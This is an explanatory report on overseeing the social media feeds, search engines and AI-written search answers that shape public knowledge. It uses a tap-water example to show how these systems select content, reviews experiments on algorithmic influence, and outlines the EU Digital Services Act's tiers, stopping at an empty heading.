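# Governance of semantic infrastructures: oversight of the feeds, search engines and chatbots that shape public knowledge

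## What semantic infrastructures are and how they select what people see

Semantic infrastructures are the shared technical systems that classify, rank, retrieve and summarise information for the public. The main examples are social media feeds, web search engines and chatbots that look things up. Each shows a given person a very small part of a body of material too large for anyone to read, so these systems affect which facts, sources and views a society comes across. Regulators, courts, auditors and independent researchers govern them by trying to establish how they select material and to change the selection where it breaks the law or does harm. This is hard mainly because people rarely see what a system left out, or why. Most practical experience comes from the European Union, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 puts extra duties on the largest online services.

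### A loose phrase for an older idea

Writers disagree about what "semantic infrastructure" covers. Sharks (2025), in *Semantic Infrastructure*, traces the idea to the Semantic Web, a proposal that Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, made around 2000 to add machine-readable meaning to web pages. The blog post *Language Is Not the Bridge* stays close to that origin, using the phrase for ontologies and taxonomies, the formal lists of concepts and relations that let databases work together. Doris Allhutter, a contributor to Iliadis, Ford and colleagues' *Semantic Media* (2022), uses it for the data, standards and methods that allow machines to learn from everyday language. The broad sense, which includes feeds and search, appears mostly in self-published work such as the working paper *Institutional Demands for Semantic Infrastructure* (2025). It calls for public or cooperative ownership of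 ranking, indexing and recommendation, and argues that regulating them means regulating "the pipes, not the water". The comparison is weak on the point that matters most, because these systems favour some content over the rest, which pipes do not do with water.

Scholars use the term "knowledge infrastructure" more often than "semantic infrastructure". Mounier and Dumas Primbault, in *Sustaining knowledge and governing its infrastructure in the digital age*, credit the first definition to Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science, who in 2010 described networks of people, artefacts and institutions that produce, share and maintain knowledge. This definition includes weather stations and universities as well as software. Two recent preprints describe categories closer to the systems this report covers. Kelly (2025), in *Situated Epistemic Infrastructures*, groups search engines, recommender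 systems and AI models as "algorithmic infrastructures", and Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, gives nearly the same list under the heading "cognitive infrastructure".

All of this work draws on Star and Ruhleder's *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), which followed the building of a shared digital library for about 1,400 worm biologists in some 120 laboratories in the early 1990s. Most of the scientists interviewed said they liked the system, but most never signed on, and many used the new World Wide Web instead. Star and Ruhleder concluded that something is infrastructure only for particular people doing a particular activity. For example, a city's water system is infrastructure for a cook, who relies on it without thinking, but not for the plumber who repairs its pipes. The most lasting of the properties they list are that infrastructure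 is invisible in normal use and that people notice it when it breaks. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Star, applied the idea to classification and, in Riva's summary, described how categories reshape people's lives while hardly anyone notices them.

People normally notice infrastructure when it breaks down, as when a server fails, but feeds and search engines can also fail without their users noticing. A feed that leaves out an important report looks to its user exactly like one that is working well, so such failures are found only when somebody looks for them.

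Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000) that search engines systematically exclude some sites and give prominence to others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident, and that this makes them a political matter as well as a technical one. The web then had about 800 million pages, and their companion paper, *Defining the Web* (2000), cited estimates that no search engine studied had indexed more than 16 percent of what it could have. They doubted that competition would correct this, and they asked for public oversight and disclosure of the ranking rules.

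Ten years later, Granka (2010), a researcher at Google and Stanford, revisited the argument in *The Politics of Search*. She accepted that search engines are gatekeepers, but held that some gatekeeping is unavoidable at that scale, that engines apply the same rule to everyone whereas news editors decide case by case, and that full disclosure would help spammers more than searchers. She also likened clicks to votes. *Does Google shape what we know?* goes further, claiming that search engines only channel attention, because the content comes from elsewhere and users determine the outcome. This is partly right, since users do influence the results, but they can vote only for pages the engine has already shown them.

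### How a feed chooses

Suppose a resident of a small town wants to know whether the local tap water is safe. Four sources have relevant information: the water company's annual test report, a national health agency's page about lead, a local newspaper's story about old lead pipes in one district, and a residents' group that has posted its own test results. The newspaper and the residents' group also post on social media.

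A feed runs on a recommender system, software that chooses and orders items without the user entering a query. A story appears in the feed only if the system selects it.

The software begins by gathering candidates. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined the code that the social network X, formerly Twitter, had made public as of 2025, and found that it collects about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. The software ranks only these posts. If nobody the resident follows has shared the lead-pipe story, the post can become a candidate only through software that predicts the resident's interests.

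That guess usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a text, a video or a user, so that similar things get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists is to treat them as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. The software multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows. In a simplified example, each list has only two numbers, one for football and one for local health. (The individual numbers in real embeddings have no such labels.) A resident at (0.9, 0.1) has a similarity of 0.99 to a match report at (0.8, 0.2) and of 0.22 to the lead-pipe story at (0.1, 0.9). The software fetches the nearest items, so it leaves out the lead-pipe story. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) simulates a video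 platform with the usual industry design. The simulated platform draws about 100 candidates from three pools: videos by followed creators, the fastest-spreading 1 percent of videos, and the videos whose embeddings are nearest to the user's interests.

Some platforms narrow the pool of posts further before the main ranking. *Connected Content Retriever* (Gupta, 2026) reports that a pre-ranking layer at LinkedIn, the professional network, passes on only a few hundred candidates. Over 70 percent of what members see there comes from their connections and the accounts they follow, which leaves less than 30 percent for everything else, including posts from strangers.

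Ranking comes next. For every candidate, a model predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, and the software adds the predictions up with weights:

score = (weight for likes × chance of a like) + (weight for replies × chance of a reply) + …

The company chooses the weights and can change them overnight. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the weight for replies from 13.5 to 5.0. A post with a 4 percent chance of drawing a reply from the user used to gain 0.54 points from that chance and now gains 0.20. The model that makes these predictions has also changed. X (2026) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, derived from the Grok model of its sister company xAI. Posts are still scored by a weighted sum that measures expected engagement, so a sober notice about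 water tests earns little if people read it and act on it without tapping the screen.

The predictions depend on profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's interests or traits. *Recommended Selves* (2026) compares the method to an actuary's, because the software predicts how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts. If people with a similar record scrolled past the water story, it appears lower in the resident's feed, however much the resident cares about lead, and nothing on the screen explains why.

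Filters remove posts at several points before and after ranking. In X's code, they remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen, or that are flagged as unsafe. A story from last week is removed even if it is still relevant, and so is a post that a classifier flags by mistake. The last step, re-ranking, adjusts the order of the whole list. For instance, if the newspaper has the top three posts, the software may move one of them down, possibly the water story, to vary the authors.

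Platforms can also test new posts before spreading them widely. The simulated video platform first shows each video roughly 200 to 500 times to a random audience, and spreads it further only if more than 15 percent of those showings lead to engagement. These figures are the simulation's settings, not measurements of a real company. Local news could struggle in such a test because a random audience includes very few people who live in the town concerned.

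The result of this selection is exposure, meaning what a system puts in front of a person. Exposure differs from availability, since the newspaper's post exists whether or not anyone is shown it. It also differs from belief, since a person may see a claim and reject it, so whether selection changes beliefs needs separate proof. Exposure depends largely on a post's position in the list. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) models one kind of user who sees 5 posts a visit on average and another who sees 20. Those averages fit a user who moves on from each post to the next with a fixed probability, 0.8 for the first kind and 0.95 for the second. On that assumption, the user who averages 20 posts sees the post in twentieth place on about 38 percent of visits, and the user who averages 5 sees it on about 1.4 percent.

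### How a search engine chooses

Now the resident types "is the tap water safe" and the town's name into a search engine. A search engine is a retrieval system, which finds and orders documents in answer to a query, so the resident's wording partly determines what it selects.

Before anyone searches, a program called a crawler has followed links from page to page and copied what it found. It misses pages that no other page links to and sites whose owners block it, so it may miss the residents' group's new website, which has no inbound links. The search engine then builds an index that, like the one at the back of a book, lists the pages on which each word occurs. If a water company publishes its test results as a scanned image, the index will include the words in them only if the engine's software can read the scan.

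Granka explains that, to match a query with pages, a search engine gives more weight to words that are frequent on a page but rare on the web, and corrects for page length. It also looks at titles, synonyms and the words other sites use when they link to the page. Current engines add embeddings, which can connect "safe to drink" with "meets the limit for lead" even though the phrases share no important words. Where that connection fails, the newspaper's plain wording gives it an advantage over the company's report, which uses technical terms.

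The search engine then ranks the matches. Links from other pages help a page rank higher, especially if those pages attract many links themselves. The health agency's general page on lead, with links from all over the country, will therefore tend to rank above a story about six streets. Links are only one kind of signal, and by 2008 Google used more than 200. The engine may also move the third result up if searchers pick it more often than the two above it, and may count it against a page if searchers quickly return from it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, an early summary of Introna and Nissenbaum, describes site owners coveting one of the ten places on the first page of results.

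A search user is still better off than a feed user in that the results page shows the source of each result and links to more results. The resident can open the second page, change the query, or notice that every result comes from the water company.

Part of that advantage disappeared when search engines began to print facts directly on the results page. In 2012 Google introduced panels drawing on the Knowledge Graph, its database of facts about people, places and things. Heather Ford, in the panel by Iliadis and colleagues, cites a 2017 study which found that those facts came mostly from Wikipedia and that Google's panels almost never credited Wikipedia outside the opening description.

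### How generative search chooses

Generative search, such as Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT search, retrieves sources and writes its own answer from them. The resident asks the same question and gets three paragraphs with a few links.

The service usually starts by rewriting the question into one or more search queries, which the resident often does not see. The wording of these queries strongly affects which sources the service finds. Searching for "annual drinking water quality report" leads to the company, while "lead contamination" leads to the newspaper. A service that sends only the first query excludes the newspaper before examining any documents.

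The software then uses the same embeddings to retrieve text. It has already split documents into passages, each with its own list of numbers, and it fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Splitting a document can separate a statement from its qualifications. The company's table may give a low figure for lead, while a note two pages earlier explains that the samples came from the treatment works, not from household taps. Old pipes add lead after the water leaves the works, so the table on its own is falsely reassuring.

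Only some of the retrieved passages then go to the language model that writes the answer. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) calls retrieval and ranking a gatekeeper for the record users receive. The paper is about officials who rely on AI briefings, but the resident is in the same position, with less time and no staff. *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* (Mitra, 2025) observes that summaries move the work of judging relevance and trustworthiness from the user to the model.

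The model may also leave out something it received. It produces text word by word according to probability, and a smooth answer to a yes-or-no question leaves little room for a residents' group that disagrees with the company. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026) write in *AI is (not) the new* that an index points to a source and leaves the reader to weigh it, whereas a language model blends sources into a single voice. A sentence from a scientific journal can then read like one from a chat forum, and disagreement between the sources disappears. They say that retrieval only partly prevents this loss and that adding citations afterwards does not undo it.

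Qadri and colleagues make a conceptual argument without measurements, and it goes somewhat too far on citations. A reader who follows a link to the company's report can check the figure and find the note about the treatment works. They also suggest holding models strictly to the retrieved text, which would make such checks more useful. But a cited source may not support the sentence it is attached to. Citations also cover only the sources used in the answer, so no link leads to the newspaper story that the software retrieved and the model left out.

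### Removal, low ranking and omission

People use "hiding" for both removing a news story and ranking it low, but a newspaper can detect removal more easily. A platform or search engine removes a story by deleting it or taking it out of the index, and the newspaper can discover this by looking for the story. A story that the software ranks low is still available to anyone who has the link, but hardly anyone comes across it. The newspaper sees its traffic drop and cannot tell whether the software ranked the story lower or readers lost interest.

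A summary that omits the story does not change the page or its search ranking, but it gives the resident an answer and so less reason to look further. The newspaper cannot easily detect the omission, because the same question may produce a different answer the next time someone asks it.

An item is either removed or not, but calling it "low" or "left out" requires a baseline, which is an alternative selection to compare with the system's output. A feed that shows 20 posts out of millions leaves out nearly everything, and that alone is not a fault. For the resident's feed, the baseline might be the same candidates ranked without profiling. For the written answer, it might be the list of passages the service retrieved. Sometimes the obvious baseline is unavailable. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking* had to compare its results with a substitute ordering because X had not published the build files needed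 to reproduce its full system.

The chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, is the most common proposal for a baseline, but it favors accounts that post often. If the resident follows 200 accounts that each post three times a day, 600 posts arrive daily. At an even pace, the top 20 cover only about the last 48 minutes. A water story that a newspaper posts once, at seven in the morning, is gone from the top 20 by eight, while a football club that posts all day keeps appearing there.

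## Establishing influence that users cannot see

Suppose the newspaper complains to a regulator that a feed buried its lead-pipe story. The regulator would have to show that the ranking, rather than the newspaper's posting habits or its readers' tastes, pushed the story down, and that residents saw less of it than they would have under a stated baseline. If the complaint concerns harm to public knowledge, the regulator would also have to show that residents knew or believed something different as a result.

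Nobody can observe the same person's beliefs both with and without the ranking. Researchers therefore assign people at random to two groups, give each group a different feed, and compare the groups' average beliefs. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them alike in everything else, so a difference between the averages comes from the feed.

The evidence needed depends on the form of oversight. A duty to tell users that software orders their feed requires only proof that it does, whereas a claim that a feed is polarising a country requires the whole chain of evidence. Five obstacles make that chain hard to establish: users often do not know that selection occurs, nobody sees the omitted items, each person sees something different, effects may be slow or small for each person, and companies hold the data.

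### What users notice

A decade ago, many Facebook users did not know that their feed showed only a selection of their friends' stories. In *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, chosen to resemble the US population roughly in age, gender, race and income. They asked each person whether a hypothetical friend's public story would appear in their feed. Twenty-five did not know that Facebook filtered anything, and they expected to see the story. They attributed missed stories to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. Participants also often thought that friends had chosen to exclude them.

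Regulators learn of many faults through complaints, but a user who blames a friend for a missing post has no reason to complain about Facebook. Most of the 15 participants who knew about the filtering worked it out by noticing that some friends appeared much more often than others.

A sample of forty people from one area cannot give a national figure, and the public has heard a lot about algorithms since then. In 2023, 24 percent of the X users recruited for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) were already using the chronological feed, which a user has to pick. But someone who knows that software ranks a feed may still miss a change in the ranking. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), volunteers installed a browser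 extension that could reorder their X feeds. Afterwards, 74.2 percent said they had noticed no impact on their experience. That figure somewhat overstates how little people notice, because it includes control groups whose feeds the extension left in their original order. Still, some of the other 25.8 percent guessed at changes that the researchers had never made.

### What nobody sees

Eslami and colleagues also built FeedVis, a tool that showed every recent post by a user's friends beside the posts that had reached the user's feed, so that users could see what had been left out. People who had not known about the filtering were at first surprised and angry, particularly when the missing posts came from close friends and family. By the end of the session, most were satisfied with what Facebook had selected. Two to six months later, most told the researchers they were about as satisfied as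 before, and many used the site more actively. A list of omitted posts can therefore show that a system's choices are acceptable as well as expose bad ones, and neither users nor regulators can judge the system without such a list.

FeedVis worked because Facebook let an outside application fetch the posts of a user's friends, and the feed drew mainly on those posts. Current feeds also include posts from strangers, so a feed could be omitting almost any post on the platform. Piccardi and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to add certain posts to people's feeds on X. They could not access all of X's posts, so they used posts from other participants' feeds.

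Personalisation adds a further difficulty, since one user's screen is poor evidence of what another saw. Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that participants would see in each type of feed. Conservative posts made up 9.3 percent of the political posts in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 54.2 percent in those of other participants. A regulator who opens a new account sees a different mix of posts from either group.

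Answers to the same question also vary from one service to the next. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and compared the 100 websites that Google's ordinary results listed most often with the 100 that an OpenAI model with web search cited most often. About 40 sites appeared on both lists, which gives a Jaccard similarity (shared sites divided by all sites on either list) of 25 percent. Whether users get a written answer at all also varies, since Google's AI Overviews appeared for only 57.8 percent of the queries.

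A feed or an answer also disappears once the user moves on. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025) calls such content ephemeral because it can influence someone and leave no record for an authority to trace. An investigator who hears of a problem a month later usually cannot recover what people saw unless somebody saved it at the time.

### Small effects on many people

Epstein and Robertson (2015) argued in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* that search engines can decide a close election through an effect too small to matter to any one voter. They ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates, stated a preference, searched with a mock engine whose ranking favoured one candidate, and stated their preference again. Biased rankings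 could raise the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate by 20 percent or more. This increase is relative, so a 20 percent rise would take 50 supporters in a group of 100 to 60.

From such a figure Epstein and Robertson calculate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn:

margin = share of voters undecided × share of those who are online × relative shift

If 10 percent of voters are undecided, 80 percent of those are online and the shift is 20 percent, the margin is 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20, or 1.6 percent. An electorate of 10 million would have 800,000 undecided voters online. If they would otherwise have split evenly, the shift gives the favoured candidate 480,000 of them and the rival 320,000, a gap of 160,000 votes.

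The arithmetic is sound, but the shift it relies on is uncertain. In the American experiments, people judged candidates in an Australian election whom they knew almost nothing about, had no other source of information, and answered within minutes. The Indian experiment is stronger on this point because it recruited real voters during the 2014 national campaign, but it too measured stated voting intentions rather than actual votes.

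It is also unclear how the effect works. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics search results that were balanced overall, and varied only the order. Opinions changed no more when the order favoured one side than when it did not. Further analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they examined. If so, ranking could still do harm, because a searcher who opens only the top three results reads whatever was ranked there. But a lopsided order would be weak evidence of changed opinions without evidence of what people opened.

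Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the original design with 1,137 people and again found shifts in opinion, this time on subjects other than elections. They say that researchers have partly or fully replicated the effect many times. Because Epstein also led the original study, this replication carries less weight than one by a separate team would. The mock search engine also has the same limits whatever the topic.

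Effects can also build up slowly. *The "multiple exposure effect"* reports that opinions shift further as people encounter more content with the same bias. An experiment that ends after one search would miss this, and one lasting a few weeks might miss most of it.

Small effects also require large experiments. Researchers often measure changes of opinion in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a simple experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group. A difference of 0.12 requires about 1,100 people per group, and one of 0.02 requires 40,000. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions lowers these numbers, but few researchers could recruit enough people to detect the smaller effect, even though it might matter across a hundred million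 users.

### The company holds the data

A platform can easily run such an experiment, and Meta did so with outside academics in 2020. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports on roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users in the United States who agreed to take part. For three months around the presidential election, a randomly chosen part of each group got a chronological feed and the rest kept the normal one.

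The chronological feed considerably changed what people saw, and they spent substantially less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 48.1 percent of what people saw, and content from the other side also fell, from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. The feed had no significant effect on political knowledge, how far apart people stood on issues, or affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

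Iyer also reports the assessment of Michael Wagner, a political communication scholar whom the project appointed as its observer. Wagner called the studies rigorous and transparent but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the academics' independence.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues later raised the most damaging objection, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the Facebook feed around the election, some of them designed to push down untrustworthy news, which the published study did not report. The changes affected the normal feed, the study's standard of comparison, in the middle of the experiment. Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in this period.

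Guess and colleagues found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut such content by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22 percent, roughly half as large. This calculation is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the experiment began weeks before the election. Bagchi and colleagues add that a surge of election falsehoods could have hidden part of the drop, in which case the changes cut untrustworthy content by more than 24 percent.

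The objection weakens the claim that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation. It bears less directly on the finding that attitudes did not change, but it means the experiment tested a feed with unusually little misinformation.

Guess and colleagues had registered their plan in advance, as good practice requires, but platforms do not register theirs. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed while it knows researchers are watching. Outsiders have also lost some ways to check, because Facebook has not updated the dataset behind the criticism since 2022, and X and Reddit have cut back access to their data.

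### Two experiments on X

Researchers can avoid depending on the company by changing the feed on the user's own computer. Piccardi and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and they made up about 10.6 percent of the average feed.

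The researchers left the feeds alone for three days and then altered them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treated users' feeds, and these users saw 91 percent fewer than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts ended 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group, and those shown more ended 2.48 degrees colder.

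Each of these shifts is only about 2 percent of the scale, although Piccardi and colleagues make them sound large by comparing them to about three years of change in American party feeling. The uncertainty is also wide, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the warmer feelings. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it is unknown whether the change lasted. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the final survey.

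Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they recruited American users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed, either chronological or algorithmic, for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished. Participants had been using different feed settings before the study, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some and off for others.

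Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Of those who switched, 25.2 percent regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, against 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points more common among those who switched. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. Among people who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, none of the political measures changed significantly.

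| Experiment | Change to the feed | People and duration | Political attitudes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms switched off | About 44,000, three months | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added on X | 1,256, seven days after a three-day baseline | About 2 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party |
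| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched on | 1,206, seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm switched off | 3,759, seven weeks | No significant change |

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than the headlines about them did, because the experiments changed different things and measured different opinions. Switching to chronological order changes everything in a feed at once. On Facebook it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content, and the effects of such changes could partly cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to cause hostility and then measured hostility, so they were more likely to find an effect. Their result shows that a ranking can affect hostility, but not that X's own ranking makes people more hostile than some other ranking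 would.

The choice of outcome matters too. Party loyalty and dislike of the other side are long-held attitudes that rarely change within weeks, and both Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues found no change in them. Views on a recent investigation or a foreign war are easier to change, and these did shift on X. The platforms also differed. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment after Elon Musk bought Twitter. They found that X's algorithm showed users more conservative posts, 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed did. They do not claim that other companies' algorithms do the same.

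For an overseer, the most useful finding is that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Users who moved to the algorithmic feed were more likely to start following conservative accounts, especially those of activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so users still see those activists' posts after turning the algorithm off. The researchers checked what each participant's chronological feed would contain at the end of the study. For people who had switched the algorithm on, it held 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than for people who had kept the chronological feed throughout.

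In the tap-water example, the resident might switch from the ranked feed to a newest-first feed. If the ranked feed had already led the resident to follow an account that calls all water testing a fraud, the new feed would keep showing that account's posts.

The asymmetry is unlikely to come from a weak experiment that missed a real effect in one direction. The group that switched the algorithm off was three times as large as the group that switched it on, and a reversal of 0.12 standard deviations would have shown up clearly. Differences between the groups are harder to rule out as an explanation. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and may have differed in ways that no survey recorded, such as a wish for control. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on the recorded traits, but they accept that unrecorded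 traits may contribute.

Experiments in which people quit a platform fit the explanation based on followed accounts, because quitting removes both those accounts and the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which quitting Facebook reduced political polarisation. In a 2020 version, quitting appeared to lower support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the significance threshold set beforehand.

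This is a problem for a method that Riva proposes for revealing hidden influence, which is to let people get used to an AI system and then take it away. Withdrawal can reveal dependence, for instance if people can no longer find local news unaided, but it can miss influence that has already changed whom they follow or what they think. So if nothing happens when an algorithm is switched off, a regulator should not take that as proof that it had no effect. A better test starts with people who have not yet used the algorithm, but they are scarce wherever it is the default.

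### Written answers and warnings

Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60 percent of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Huang and colleagues cite earlier Pew research in which people clicked ordinary links about half as often when a summary appeared, and clicked a source inside the summary on 1 percent of visits. Most readers of a summary therefore don't open a page that might contradict it.

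Some of the evidence on opinions comes from a predecessor of these summaries, the featured snippet, which is an extract from one web page shown above the search results. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that some users moved towards the position presented in the snippet on a debated topic such as school uniforms, and used the snippet's criteria to explain their own view. A snippet that focuses on the cost of uniforms, for instance, could lead a reader to argue about cost and overlook discipline or self-expression. An overseer who measures only whether people changed sides would miss this effect.

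Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, tested biased answer boxes in two randomised experiments and a simulated voice assistant in a third. A single spoken answer shifted voting preferences by more than 40 percent, measured on the same relative scale as in the search experiments. As in those experiments, participants were undecided and had no stake in the contest, so the figure is probably an upper limit on the effect in a real election.

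Riva cites a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that AI systems persuade better than people do. In the experiment, people debated a chatbot on a set topic. Someone who asks a search engine about tap water is not expecting an argument, and might be less guarded or less interested than a debater. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far an ordinary search answer moves opinion.

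The wording of an answer may also affect how far people trust it. Huang and colleagues compared answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, with and without web search. Compared with the answers written without search, tentative words such as "perhaps" were 40 percent rarer in those written with search and 60 percent rarer in Google's AI Overviews. They conclude that hedging disappears while confident language remains, but their word counts support this only weakly, because words of certainty also became rarer, by 30 and 50 percent respectively. They studied only the text, so it is still unknown whether the missing caution changes readers' minds.

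There is little evidence that warnings protect people from influence they do not notice. Epstein and Li report that in one of the 2015 experiments, with more than 2,000 Americans, only 8.6 percent of participants recognised that the search results were biased, and those people shifted further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. This does not show that warnings backfire, because the experiment did not control who noticed the bias. Those who noticed it may have read the results more closely, and so been exposed to more of the slant.

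A fairer test chooses at random who sees the label. *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023) recruited people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms and gave each a page of ten results. Some pages had no labels, some marked each result as for or against, and some also highlighted the words that label was based on. People who saw labels clicked on a wider range of views, but their opinions did not change systematically. This may be all a regulator should want from such labels.

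### How much people choose for themselves

Sceptics argue that people's own choices explain most of what they see, so regulators are worrying about the wrong thing. Their best-known evidence is a 2015 Facebook study of how often its users met news from the other political side. The Society Pages, a sociology website that criticised the study, reports that the algorithm showed conservatives 5 percent less liberal content and liberals 8 percent less conservative content than an unranked feed would have. It adds that users then filtered further by what they clicked, with conservatives clicking on 17 percent fewer opposing stories and liberals on 6 percent fewer. Facebook concluded that individual choice played the larger role.

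Conservatives' own clicks removed more opposing news than the algorithm did (about 17 percent against 5), but for liberals the algorithm removed more (about 8 percent against 6). Together, the two filters left conservatives with about 79 percent (0.95 × 0.83) of the opposing news they would otherwise have read, and liberals with about 86 percent (0.92 × 0.94). Clicks only partly reflect choice, since people click more on items near the top and the algorithm decides which items those are.

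The Meta experiments of 2020 give the sceptics better support. Iyer describes one that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Another removed reshared posts from people's feeds, which lowered the share of untrustworthy news, but opinions again did not change. A third study, covering 208 million American users, found that Pages and Groups, which people join by choice, were more politically one-sided than posts from friends. But it also found that liberal and conservative audiences separated further at each step from what people could have seen, to what the feed showed them, to what they clicked on. The study attributes this to both the algorithm and users.

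The experiments on X test the sceptics' case more rigorously, because random assignment rules out personal choice as an explanation for the difference between the groups. Piccardi and colleagues' participants still chose which accounts to follow, yet the order of posts changed their feelings. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm also influenced which accounts people chose to follow. A later survey would record the activist accounts that people began to follow as personal preference, although some people would not have followed them without the ranking. Any calculation that subtracts choice from total exposure and attributes the remainder to the algorithm will therefore understate the algorithm's influence.

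The sceptics are still right that a feed does not change people's political allegiance. X's algorithm showed more conservative content to Democrats as well as to Republicans and independents, yet the opinions of Democrats barely changed, although the sample was too small for a firm comparison between the groups. A regulator could use this evidence to argue that X's ranking in 2023 changed whom some people followed and some of their views on current events, but not that it changed which party they supported.

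## Deciding which services the law reaches and where free speech limits it

The newspaper with the lead-pipe story also needs an authority with power over the service it is complaining about. The right authority depends on what the service does, how many people use it and where the company has its European office. In the United States, an authority's power also depends on whether courts treat the service's selection of content as the company's own speech.

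### The tiers of the Digital Services Act

The DSA applies to intermediaries, meaning companies that transmit, store or find material that other people supply. Its duties build up in tiers. All intermediaries, including internet access providers, must publish their terms and name a contact point. Hosting services, which store users' material, must also act on reports of illegal content and tell users why they removed or demoted their posts. Online platforms, which spread that material to the public, must also explain the main criteria of their recommender systems, unless they are small firms.

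The top tier consists of platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires their providers to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of the service "and its related systems". These include risks to elections, civic discourse, freedom of expression and media pluralism. Article 35 requires providers to act against the risks they find, and Article 37 requires them to pay for a yearly compliance audit. Vetted researchers can also obtain data from them. The Commission and a national regulator supervise these duties, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

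User numbers are a crude measure of influence. A service used by everyone in Portugal would have fewer than 11 million users, so its provider would owe none of these extra duties, however much the country relied on it. The top-tier rules also do little to help a single complainant. One buried story is not a society-wide risk, so the newspaper would need to show a pattern, such as a feed ranking local news low across a whole region.

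### How ChatGPT became a search engine

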